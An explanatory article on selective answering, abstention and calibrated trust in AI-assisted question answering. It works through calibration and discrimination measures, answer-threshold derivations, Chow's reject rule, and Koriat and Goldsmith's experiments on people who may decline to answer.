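# Selective answering: how the option to abstain affects accuracy and trust when people answer questions with AI help

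## What selective answering is, and what calibrated trust means

Selective answering means answering some questions and declining others, depending on how sure one is of each answer. The opposite is forced answering, where every question must get an answer, however weak the grounds. Psychologists have studied this choice in experiments on memory and general knowledge, and computer scientists have studied it in classifiers under the name selective prediction. AI assistants are a new setting for it because they give a fluent answer to almost any question, and the person who asked must then decide whether to adopt that answer, replace it or leave the question open. This decision matters most when a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one, as with the dose of a drug.

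*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes experiments in which participants had to say what vehicle the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that advised participants, named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car suited Monica's practical and resourceful nature. A wrong answer like this may look plausible to a participant who has never seen the film, who can type "Fiat 500", type something else, or write "I don't know". Other chatbots were wrong too: ChatGPT-5.5 named a scooter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a Toyota Auris, and Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that Monica has no car of her own. These three better-known chatbots were frequently right on the other questions, and the researchers chose film details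 that online text rarely mentions, so the example doesn't show how often chatbots err.

### Where abstention can happen

Abstention, the act of declining to give an answer, can enter this exchange at three points.

The AI can abstain before the participant reads anything. Computer scientists describe such a system as a pair (f, g), where f produces an answer to a question x, and the selector g equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. This scheme goes back to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. The selector usually compares an uncertainty score with a cut-off. With a reliable uncertainty score and a strict cut-off, the system would have withheld Step 3.5 Flash's answer about a Fiat from the participant.

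The person can also abstain after reading the AI's answer. The selector is then the person's own sense of whether they know, which the AI's answer may already have shifted. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice makes people far less willing to say "I don't know". They counted blanks, admissions of ignorance and random typing as declining, and any attempt at an answer, even one as tentative as "green?", as answering.

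In deferral, the AI abstains and the system hands the case to a person. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, describes how a system can withhold a low-confidence identification but keep it as a candidate that an expert can examine. When a system defers, we need to specify whose abstentions we are counting. If an AI answers 70 of 100 questions and hands the other 30 to a clerk who answers them all, the AI has declined 30 questions but the system has declined none.

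### The measures, on ten answers

An invented example illustrates the measures used in this field. Anna, Ben and Carla are judges, people who must answer a question using advice from an AI or another expert. All three give the same ten answers, six of which are right, and differ only in how confident they say they are.

| Answers | Outcome | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 60% | 80% | 100% |
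| 5–6 | right | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 8–10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that get an answer, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Under forced answering, each judge has a coverage of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. If Ben declines whenever his confidence is below 50%, he answers only questions 1 to 4 and question 7, so his coverage drops to 50% and his selective accuracy rises to 80%. He avoids three errors but gives up two right answers. Technical papers often report selective risk instead, which with simple right-or-wrong scoring is one minus selective accuracy, or 20% for Ben. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every possible cut-off produces the risk-coverage curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes as a picture of the whole trade-off.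 The best point on the curve for a judge depends on the answer threshold, which is the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Ben was perfectly calibrated. He was 80% confident in five answers and got four right, and 40% confident in another five and got two right. Anna was also perfectly calibrated, since she was 60% confident in ten answers and got six right. Carla was overconfident, since she was 80% confident in four answers and got them all wrong.

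Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give the usual formula. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin (ignoring its sign), and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

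ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Anna and Ben both score zero. Carla scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The formula drops the sign, so a reader could not tell from the score alone whether she was overconfident or underconfident.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Carla's right answer has the higher confidence in all 24, so her AUC is 1. Ben's right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so his AUC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71. All of Anna's pairs are ties, so her AUC is 0.5, the value that coin-flipping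 would produce.

Anna is therefore a calibrated judge who cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same pattern, a constant confidence of 0.6, to show that calibration in an AI does not imply discrimination. Being allowed to abstain would not improve Anna's accuracy, because she would have to choose which questions to decline at random. If she declined five, the remaining five would still be 60% correct on average. Carla has the opposite problem. She ranks her answers perfectly, but her confidence never falls below 50%, so under Ben's rule of declining below 50% she would answer all ten questions. She would need to be told that when she says 80%, her answer is wrong.

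Between these extremes, a well-calibrated model may still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71, the same as Ben's. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

Real people's discrimination can be close to Anna's. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a chatbot's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants' AUC was about 0.6, while the models' own internal confidence reached roughly 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of question. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are several generations old, so these figures don't describe current assistants. Measuring calibration also takes a lot of data. Each participant rated forty answers, and the researchers still had to pool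 everyone's ratings to compute the calibration error. Ten answers are therefore too few to assess a person's calibration, though they are enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Trust and reliance

Anna's confidence was in her own answers, but a judge with an AI's help also holds a view of the AI. Research on that view distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Lee and See's influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance means acting on what the machine has produced. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on.

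Under Lee and See's definition, which is the one in general use, trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is analogous to discrimination in confidence judgments. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and a participant gives each of its answers a 60% chance of being right, the participant's trust is calibrated but has no resolution, so they will find the Fiat answer as believable as a correct one.

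Overreliance is acting on the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a participant types "Fiat 500". Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Abstention fits these categories a little awkwardly. A person who writes "I don't know" after a wrong AI answer has avoided overreliance but still hasn't answered the question correctly. Writing "I don't know" after a right AI answer is a mild form of underreliance, since the person has asserted nothing false.

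Reliance is an act, so researchers can observe it. The simplest measure is how often people agree with an AI, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that this doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from those who already thought the same. Two other measures compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far a numerical estimate moves toward the AI's, so someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way.

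None of these numbers measures trust, and trust scores do not measure whether reliance was appropriate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and they insist that it be judged case by case, by whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it, and the reverse for human experts. One student said AI was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Such interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they show that trust cannot be inferred directly from use.

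### Confidence in one's answer and trust in the AI

In nearly every experiment on abstention, it also matters whether researchers ask about the person's own final answer, a single AI answer, or the AI as a source. Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants in one of their studies, "How confident are you about your answer?" Steyvers and colleagues asked for the probability that the AI's answer was correct. Participants in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) rated how much they agreed with the sentence "I trust the AI's predictions."

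Participants' confidence in an answer can differ from their trust in the AI. One participant remembers that Monica's car was a Toyota Aygo, so she is highly confident in that answer and thinks less of the chatbot for saying it was a Fiat. Another answers "Fiat 500" because the chatbot seems reliable. A third gives the chatbot's answer because he half-remembers a small car and takes the reply as confirmation. All three report the same high confidence, so a researcher couldn't infer their trust in the AI from those ratings.

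Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, separately measured people's confidence in the AI and in themselves as they planned events such as a camping trip. In the first study, 200 participants could request AI advice, and they were more likely to do so when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned advice among 300 participants, and receiving it raised both kinds of confidence. There is therefore no fixed rule for inferring one kind of confidence from the other.

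Self-confidence also distorts the behavioural measures. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis, with only 27 participants, of cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Higher confidence in the first answer was associated with lower odds of switching to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). A low switching rate may therefore reflect self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI. *Why not both?* (2023) also warns against confusing the two.

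For these reasons, the rise in confidence that Marcoccia and colleagues observed under AI advice is not a finding about trust, and they do not present it as one. They list trust in the AI as one possible reason people stop saying "I don't know". People may also find it easier to commit to an answer already on the screen, or its fluency may keep them from feeling the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they ask participants about both the answer and the AI.

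### What the option to decline adds

Under forced answering, a judge has no way to show which answers he doubts. Anyone who receives Ben's ten answers can't tell that he thinks five of them are probably wrong. If he may decline, he can leave those five unanswered, and a supervisor can count them or pass them to somebody who has seen the film.

An older result suggests that people's doubts about AI answers can go unused when they can't abstain. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot's answer and then had to choose their own. The researchers later analyzed only the responses in which the wording of the chatbot's explanation ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants were better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them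 lacked the specialist knowledge to turn their doubts into better answers. Across the experiments, when they overrode the chatbot they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the chatbot on the same questions. An "I don't know" option would have let them act on their doubts without choosing an answer, but this is an inference, because the study did not include one.

Yona and colleagues object to abstention as the solution, at least when the AI is the one abstaining. An AI that withholds every answer it holds with 60% confidence also withholds the six in ten that are right. They would have the AI give the answer in words that match its confidence, which keeps the information. That seems a fair point about what the AI should display, but the judge still has to decide whether to enter an answer or leave the line blank.

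The option to decline does not by itself make anyone's confidence more accurate. When Ben reports 40% confidence, he has a 40% chance of being right, whether or not he can abstain. But measured calibration can still appear to improve. Suppose Carla answers only when she is completely certain. She answers six questions, all correctly, and her expected calibration error on those six is zero, down from 0.32, although she would still put 80% on each of the four wrong answers if asked. An experiment that compares calibration under forced and selective answering should therefore also collect a best guess and a confidence rating for the questions people decline, and compute the error over the full set.

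## Theory: when declining is better than answering

In the ten-answer example, Ben declined whenever his confidence fell below 50%. Whether 50% was a sensible cut-off depends on what a right answer, a wrong answer and a blank are each worth. A short calculation from those three values gives the answer threshold.

### Deriving the answer threshold

Let a correct answer score +1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention −c. L is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one, and c is the price of leaving the question open. If a judge has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

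p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores −c for certain. Answering is therefore better when p(1 + L) − L is greater than −c, which rearranges to

p > (L − c) ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. When abstaining is free, the threshold is 50% for L = 1, 90% for L = 9 and 99% for L = 99. For example, when L = 9, a judge who gets nine out of ten questions right gains nine points and loses nine on the one error, for the same score as abstaining on all ten. By this standard, Ben's rule was right for L = 1 but far too lax for L = 9, where even his 80% answers lose points on average, so he should have declined all ten questions.

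A cost of abstaining lowers the threshold by 1 ÷ (1 + L) for every unit of c:

| Cost of a wrong answer | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% | always answer |
| L = 9 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| L = 99 | 99% | 98.5% | 98% | 96% |

The effect of c, the harm from a blank, depends on its size relative to L, the harm from an error. When both equal 1, a blank is as harmful as an error, so the judge should guess however weak the grounds. If L is 99 instead, a c of 1 barely matters.

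The number of possible answers also affects when to abstain. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a threshold of 50% or less never gives a reason to abstain. On an open question, such as which car Monica drives, the best guess may have only a 10% chance of being right, so even a low threshold can rule it out.

The same formula gives the penalty for a wrong answer that makes a chosen confidence threshold t optimal. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, that penalty is t ÷ (1 − t) points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this penalty for AI benchmarks.

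Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that only the threshold matters for comparing judges on the same questions. Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes neither the threshold nor anyone's rank. L = 9 with c = 1 and L = 4 with c = 0 both give a threshold of 80%, so they are the same scoring scheme in different units. If we rescale the scores so that a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right one 1, a blank is worth exactly the threshold. With L = 9 and c = 0, for example, a blank is worth nine-tenths of a right answer. Asking a hospital or a law firm how much a blank should be worth on this scale may be a more intuitive way to find out what it wants.

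### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow published an early version of the rule in 1957, in work on machines that recognize printed characters, and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a machine calculates the probability of each possible label and rejects the case if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Engineers usually write the rule with losses instead of scores. A right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, so the machine answers when p is above 1 − d. Under the scores above, a judge who abstains scores 1 + c lower than one who answers correctly, and a judge who answers wrongly scores 1 + L lower. Scaling the loss for an error to 1 gives d = (1 + c) ÷ (1 + L). For L = 9 and c = 1, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%, as in the table.

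*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through this same case for a yes-or-no classifier. The classifier labels a case positive if its probability of being positive is above 80%, negative if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so Chow's rule doesn't require perfect calibration. A judge only needs to know which side of the threshold each answer falls on.

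Chow also found a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. A judge who raises the cut-off gives up the least certain answers first. If the judge is calibrated and the cut-off is at 60%, the next ten abstentions avoid about four errors and lose about six right answers. At 90%, the next ten avoid about one error and lose about nine right answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's results to measurement outcomes, describes abstaining as most effective at first and less so as the error rate falls.

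### How much coverage a low error rate costs

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. At one end of the best possible risk-coverage curve, the learner answers everything, with whatever error remains. At the other end, it answers as much as it can without making any errors.

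Their solution for the error-free end applies when a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is true, and a set of correctly labelled examples. The learner crosses off every rule that conflicts with an example, then answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree on it. The true rule always remains, so a unanimous answer can't be wrong. The guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases the learner must reject is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

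This guarantee can disappear when the set of rules is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case, using classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, in which a learner that must never err has to reject everything. They concluded that anyone aiming for very small risks may have to accept very high rejection rates. Their proofs assume noise-free data, which a person with an AI adviser does not have, so a demand for zero errors is likely to be harder to meet in practice than in their theory.

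### Two judges compared

In an invented example, which of two judges is better depends on the choice of L. Judge A answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. Judge B answers 70 of the same questions, gets 67 right and abstains on the other 30. A's score is 84 − 16L and B's is 67 − 3L − 30c.

| Scoring | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (L = 0, c = 0) | 84 | 67 |
| L = 1, c = 0 | 68 | 64 |
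| L = 9, c = 0 | −60 | 40 |
| L = 9, c = 1 | −60 | 10 |
| L = 9, c = 3.33 | −60 | −60 |
| L = 99, c = 0 | −1,500 | −230 |

A has higher raw accuracy and still leads slightly when the penalty for an error is no larger than the reward for a right answer. If abstaining carries no penalty, the two tie when 17 = 13L, at an error penalty L of about 1.3, and B leads when L is higher. At L = 9, B leads by 100 points. Because B abstains 30 times, a penalty of about 3.3 points per abstention would erase that lead.

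These break-even points follow from the answer threshold. Suppose that A and B gave identical answers to the 70 questions B attempted. On the other 30, A must then have got 17 right and 13 wrong, a success rate of 57%. A therefore outscores B only if answers with a 57% chance of being right are worth giving. The threshold equals 57% when L is 1.3 and abstaining carries no penalty, and also when L is 9 and abstaining carries a penalty of 3.3. Where only average performance counts and errors carry no special penalty, the option to abstain matters less, because the threshold is low and few answers fall below it.

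Someone who leaves all 100 questions blank scores zero when abstention is free. Ravikumar notes that a judge beats this score exactly when selective accuracy exceeds the threshold. At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, so A does more harm than good with 84%, while B exceeds the threshold with 96%. At L = 99 neither reaches the required 99%, and a supervisor would do better to consult neither judge. That advice reverses if blanks are heavily penalized. At L = 9 and c = 3.33, leaving every question blank scores −333, much worse than either A or B.

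The ranking of real systems also changes with the penalty for wrong answers. When Ravikumar rescored published results for eight language models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer and fifth with a penalty of 2.

### Higher accuracy, worse measured calibration

When confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, abstention usually raises accuracy on the questions that are answered. Measured calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves.

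Take a judge who gives 60 answers at 60% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 40 answers at 95% confidence, of which 34 are right. The hesitant answers are perfectly calibrated. The confident ones are right only 85% of the time, a gap of 0.10. Over all 100 answers, accuracy is 70% and the expected calibration error is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04

If the judge now declines the 60 hesitant questions, accuracy rises to 85%, but the expected calibration error also rises to 0.10, even though the judge is no more overconfident than before. At 95% confidence, 38 of the 40 remaining answers should be right, and only 34 were. The same shortfall of four existed before the judge declined any questions, but it was averaged over 100 answers instead of 40.

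Someone who cared only about calibration error could drop the 40 confident answers instead, which would reduce the expected calibration error to zero but also lower accuracy to 60%. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) makes the general point that calibration and accuracy on the accepted answers are separate goals, and that pursuing calibration can lower accuracy.

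The overconfidence lowers the score if the threshold lies between 85% and 95%. At L = 9, the judge thinks the 95% answers are above the 90% threshold and expects them to earn 38 − 18 = 20 points, but they actually score 34 − 54 = −20. At L = 1, the same overconfidence would be harmless because both 85% and 95% are well above the 50% threshold. A calibration error averaged over all confidence levels is the same in both cases.

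Abstaining can also improve measured calibration, as it did when Carla kept only her certain answers. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and rejected answers whose stated confidence fell below a cut-off. As the cut-off rose from 0 to 0.71, coverage dropped from 98.7% to 63.7%, the error rate fell from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.067 to 0.018. Gemini's most confident answers happened to be its best calibrated, and 91% of the 189 answers in the top confidence band were right.

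The direction of the effect therefore depends on where the model is miscalibrated on the confidence scale. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, measured calibration only on accepted cases and compared several ways of choosing them. Rejecting cases that looked unlike the training data sometimes left the calibration error higher than not abstaining. They got better results with a selector trained to spot unreliable confidence, whether high or low. Ravikumar concludes that comparing two models' calibration figures means little unless their coverage is also reported.

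### If confidence does not discriminate

The case for selective answering depends on the judge being less confident about the questions they are more likely to get wrong. Anna, who is 60% confident in every answer, can't tell which questions to skip, but she can use her overall success rate to decide whether to answer all of them or none. At L = 9 her ten answers would score 6 − 36 = −30, so she should decline them all, while at L = 1 she should answer them all.

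Abstaining can make a model's remaining predictions worse if its confidence is misleading. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The models abstained on the cases they were most uncertain about. For MedFuse, a model that combines both kinds of data, the AUC was 0.739 across all patients but 0.705 when averaged over different levels of coverage, the share of cases answered. Abstaining therefore made it slightly worse at telling patients who had a condition from those who did not. The researchers traced the problem to rare conditions, for which the models often assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones.

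MedFuse's overall calibration error was low, which would have reassured anyone who checked only that figure. When the researchers retrained the model to give more weight to patients with rare conditions, the AUC under abstention rose to 0.764, but the overall calibration error more than doubled. This AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, not how many of its accepted predictions are wrong. A model that accepts mostly obvious healthy cases can make few errors and still rank the remaining sick patients badly. The study is strong evidence that abstention can fail the sick minority, but weaker evidence that it raises the error rate.

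Ortiz tested another way in which confidence might fail, by cutting the frames that Gemini saw from as many as 18 per video to 6. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concluded that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence. That conclusion seems too strong, because losing most of the frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, which gave little reason for confidence to fall sharply. The same cut-off of 0.71 still kept the error rate on accepted answers at about 9%, though more abstentions reduced coverage from 63.7% to 53.7%. The cut-off might have failed if Gemini had lost more evidence, but this experiment did not test that.

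*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities also stop Chow's single threshold from being the best possible rule, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. On remote-sensing images, this gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections. A judge could do something similar informally, for instance by requiring more confidence for film trivia than for arithmetic because experience has shown that "90% sure" answers are right less often on film trivia.

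### If nobody knows the costs

The formula requires values for L and c, which are usually unknown in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this objection to methods like Chow's. Few hospitals could say how many correct diagnoses make up for a wrong one, and the number would differ between a missed fracture and a missed tumour.

A rough figure is often enough, which weakens this objection. When abstaining carries no penalty, a supervisor choosing between judges A and B needs to know only whether an error does more harm than 1.3 right answers do good. For most medical or legal questions, it almost certainly does. Ravikumar suggests publishing each model's score across a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the result that matches how harmful an error would be for them. The difficulty remains when the plausible range of penalties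 includes the break-even point. If the penalty for a blank is somewhere between 2 and 5 points at L = 9, the supervisor cannot tell from the example whether A or B is better.

Engineers often avoid choosing a value for L, the penalty for an error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. One is to fix a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and answer as many questions as possible within it. The other is to fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. People can agree on either limit more easily than on a value for L, but the limit they choose still implies one. If a cap on errors leads to a cut-off at 80% confidence, the system behaves as though one error cancelled out four right answers and blanks counted as zero.

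A cap on the average error rate can also allow answers that should have been left blank, because the answer threshold applies to each answer separately. If a judge gives 50 answers with a 99% chance of being right and ten with a 75% chance, the expected selective accuracy is 95%, above the 90% threshold for L = 9. Yet each of the ten weaker answers has an expected score of 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, so dropping them would raise the judge's expected total score by 15 points.

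### If abstaining leads nowhere better

So far c has been a fixed number, but in most settings it depends on what happens after someone declines. Suppose an abstention sends the question to an expert who is right with probability q and charges a fee k, in the same units as the scores. Abstaining is then worth q − (1 − q)L − k, and the condition for answering becomes

p > q − k ÷ (1 + L)

The judge should answer if their own chance of being right exceeds the expert's minus a discount for the fee. With L = 9, a fee of 1 and an expert who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 85%. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 50%. A judge who is 70% sure should then answer, even though an error is just as bad as before, because the expert would be wrong more often.

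The fee can also rise with the number of abstentions. An expert who can handle five of B's 30 abstentions in an afternoon may rush the other 25, which lowers q, or leave them until the next day, which raises k. Either change lowers the threshold for everyone in the queue. A designer who tests abstention with an idle expert is therefore likely to overestimate its value.

Averages can also hide which groups abstention harms most. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the competence to answer them. Declining is correct for each question on its own, but if Swahili speakers have no other source, c is much higher for them than for English speakers who can search elsewhere. He recommends reporting abstention rates and selective accuracy for each group, on questions of similar difficulty, to distinguish real limits in competence from needless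 refusals.

### When not acting is itself a decision

Leaving a quiz question blank changes nothing outside the quiz, but when a doctor can't decide whether a patient is ill, the patient still either gets treatment or doesn't. If the default is no treatment, answering "I don't know" has the same effect on the patient as answering "not ill", even though the form lists them as separate options.

Suppose that treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, leaving a sick patient untreated does 9, and treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated does none. If the patient is sick with probability r, the expected harm is 1 − r with treatment and 9r without it. Treatment is better when r is above 10%.

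A doctor who has learned to answer only when 90% sure will abstain on a patient with a 30% chance of being sick, since neither "sick" at 30% nor "healthy" at 70% reaches the threshold. If the patient then goes untreated, the expected harm is 2.7, nearly four times the 0.7 expected from treatment. The 90% threshold rests on the assumption that abstaining does the same harm whatever the true answer is. Here the expected harm of abstaining is 9r, where r is the chance that the patient is sick, so it rises with that chance. An AI that declines in such a case can do the same harm if the clinician takes the lack of an answer as a reason to undertreat.

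Abstaining becomes a distinct third option again if it leads to something useful, such as a test. Suppose a perfectly accurate test costs 0.5 units, including any harm from the delay. Testing is best when 0.5 is less than both 9r and 1 − r, which holds for patients whose chance of being sick is between about 6% and 50%. The doctor should send patients below that range home and treat those above it at once. The patient at 30% should have the test. If the test costs 0.8, the range shrinks to between about 9% and 20%, and the same patient should go straight to treatment. If it costs more than 0.9, no patient falls in the range, and the doctor should always act on the best available guess.

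Fisch and colleagues found a version of this problem in a model that uses chest scans to predict whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. They tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the system kept only the model's most confident predictions, these were mainly for patients at very low risk. It excluded a disproportionate number of the patients who later developed cancer, the people who most needed a prediction. The selector that screened out predictions with unreliable confidence, rather than simply low confidence, excluded relatively fewer of them.

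Fisch and colleagues also consider a patient whose true risk of cancer is 30%. A forecast of "no cancer" would probably be correct, but a doctor who saw only that forecast, or no forecast at all, might do nothing, while one who saw the 30% figure might change the patient's care. With the harms in the invented case, treatment becomes the better choice at a risk of 10%.

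## Experiments on people who may decline, without AI

The answer threshold only helps people who can tell roughly how likely they are to be right. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) tested this ability in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. They gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. One question was to name the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their answers from memory, and others chose from five options.

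In the first round, the students had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. In the second round, they could leave questions blank at no cost. One group earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, on a random sample of 15 questions. The other group earned one shekel for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong answer, and all their answers counted. In the previous section's terms, L was 1 for the first group and 10 for the second, so the thresholds were 50% and 91%. Students who finished below zero did not have to pay, which softened the ten-shekel penalty.

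### What the students gained and lost

In the table, "accuracy" means selective accuracy and "correct" means right answers as a share of all 60 questions. The forced-answering figures are averages over both payoff groups.

| | Forced answering | May decline, lose 1 per error | May decline, lose 10 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: accuracy | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| From memory: correct | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
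| Five options: accuracy | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options: correct | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

When they had to answer every question, students who wrote answers from memory got about 28 right and 32 wrong on average. When they could decline and faced a one-shekel penalty, they got about 23 right and 7 wrong, so they gave up five right answers to avoid 25 errors. The trade was less favourable on the multiple-choice test, where students gave up about ten right answers to avoid 17 errors.

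Among students who answered from memory, the higher penalty did not seem to reduce correct answers, but the ten-shekel group happened to know more from the start. After adjusting for this and combining both tests, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the higher penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%. When students had to answer every question, they averaged 55%. Compared with that score, the option to decline with a small penalty raised accuracy by about 26 points and lowered the share of questions answered correctly by about 10. The higher penalty raised accuracy by about 7 more points and lowered that share by another 5 or 6.

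Stronger incentives can raise accuracy further. In experiments that Koriat and Goldsmith published in 1994, some participants would lose all their winnings if they gave one wrong answer. A quarter of them made no errors, but the group as a whole gave fewer correct answers than people who faced a milder penalty.

### How people decide whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith explain these results with a three-step model. A person retrieves the best candidate answer from memory, judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring), and gives the answer if that probability meets a criterion (control). The payoffs set the criterion, so this is the threshold rule from decision theory, except that the person uses their own estimate of the probability instead of the true one.

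Only about 1% of answers changed between the two rounds, and the changes were as likely to make an answer worse as better. Being free to decline therefore didn't improve anyone's memory, and accuracy rose only because students withheld answers. Their confidence had averaged 89% for the answers they later volunteered and 29% for those they withheld. When the researchers estimated a single criterion for each student, these criteria accounted for 92% of all decisions to answer or decline.

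The average criterion was 61% with the one-shekel penalty and 84% with the ten-shekel penalty, compared with ideal values of 50% and 91%. Students raised their criterion when the penalty was larger, but by less than the ideal amount. The criterion may also depend on factors unrelated to payoffs. In a second experiment, students who had already completed a round of forced answering used an average criterion of 75%, while those who began with the option to decline used 56%.

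Students also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. When students answered from memory, gamma was 0.97 between confidence and the decision to answer, but 0.87 between confidence and being right. On the multiple-choice test, the figures were 0.93 and 0.68.

### Why the price depends on discrimination

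The researchers simulated a perfectly calibrated person who knows the answer to half the questions and whose confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. In a continuous version of this simulation, a criterion of t gives

selective accuracy = (1 + t) ÷ 2

correct answers ÷ all questions = (1 − t²) ÷ 2

Raising the criterion from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 50% to 75% but reduces the share of questions answered correctly from 50% to 37.5%. Raising it to 0.9 increases accuracy to 95% but reduces that share to 9.5%. As in Chow's analysis, each further gain in accuracy requires giving up more correct answers. This matches what happened when the penalty rose from one shekel to ten.

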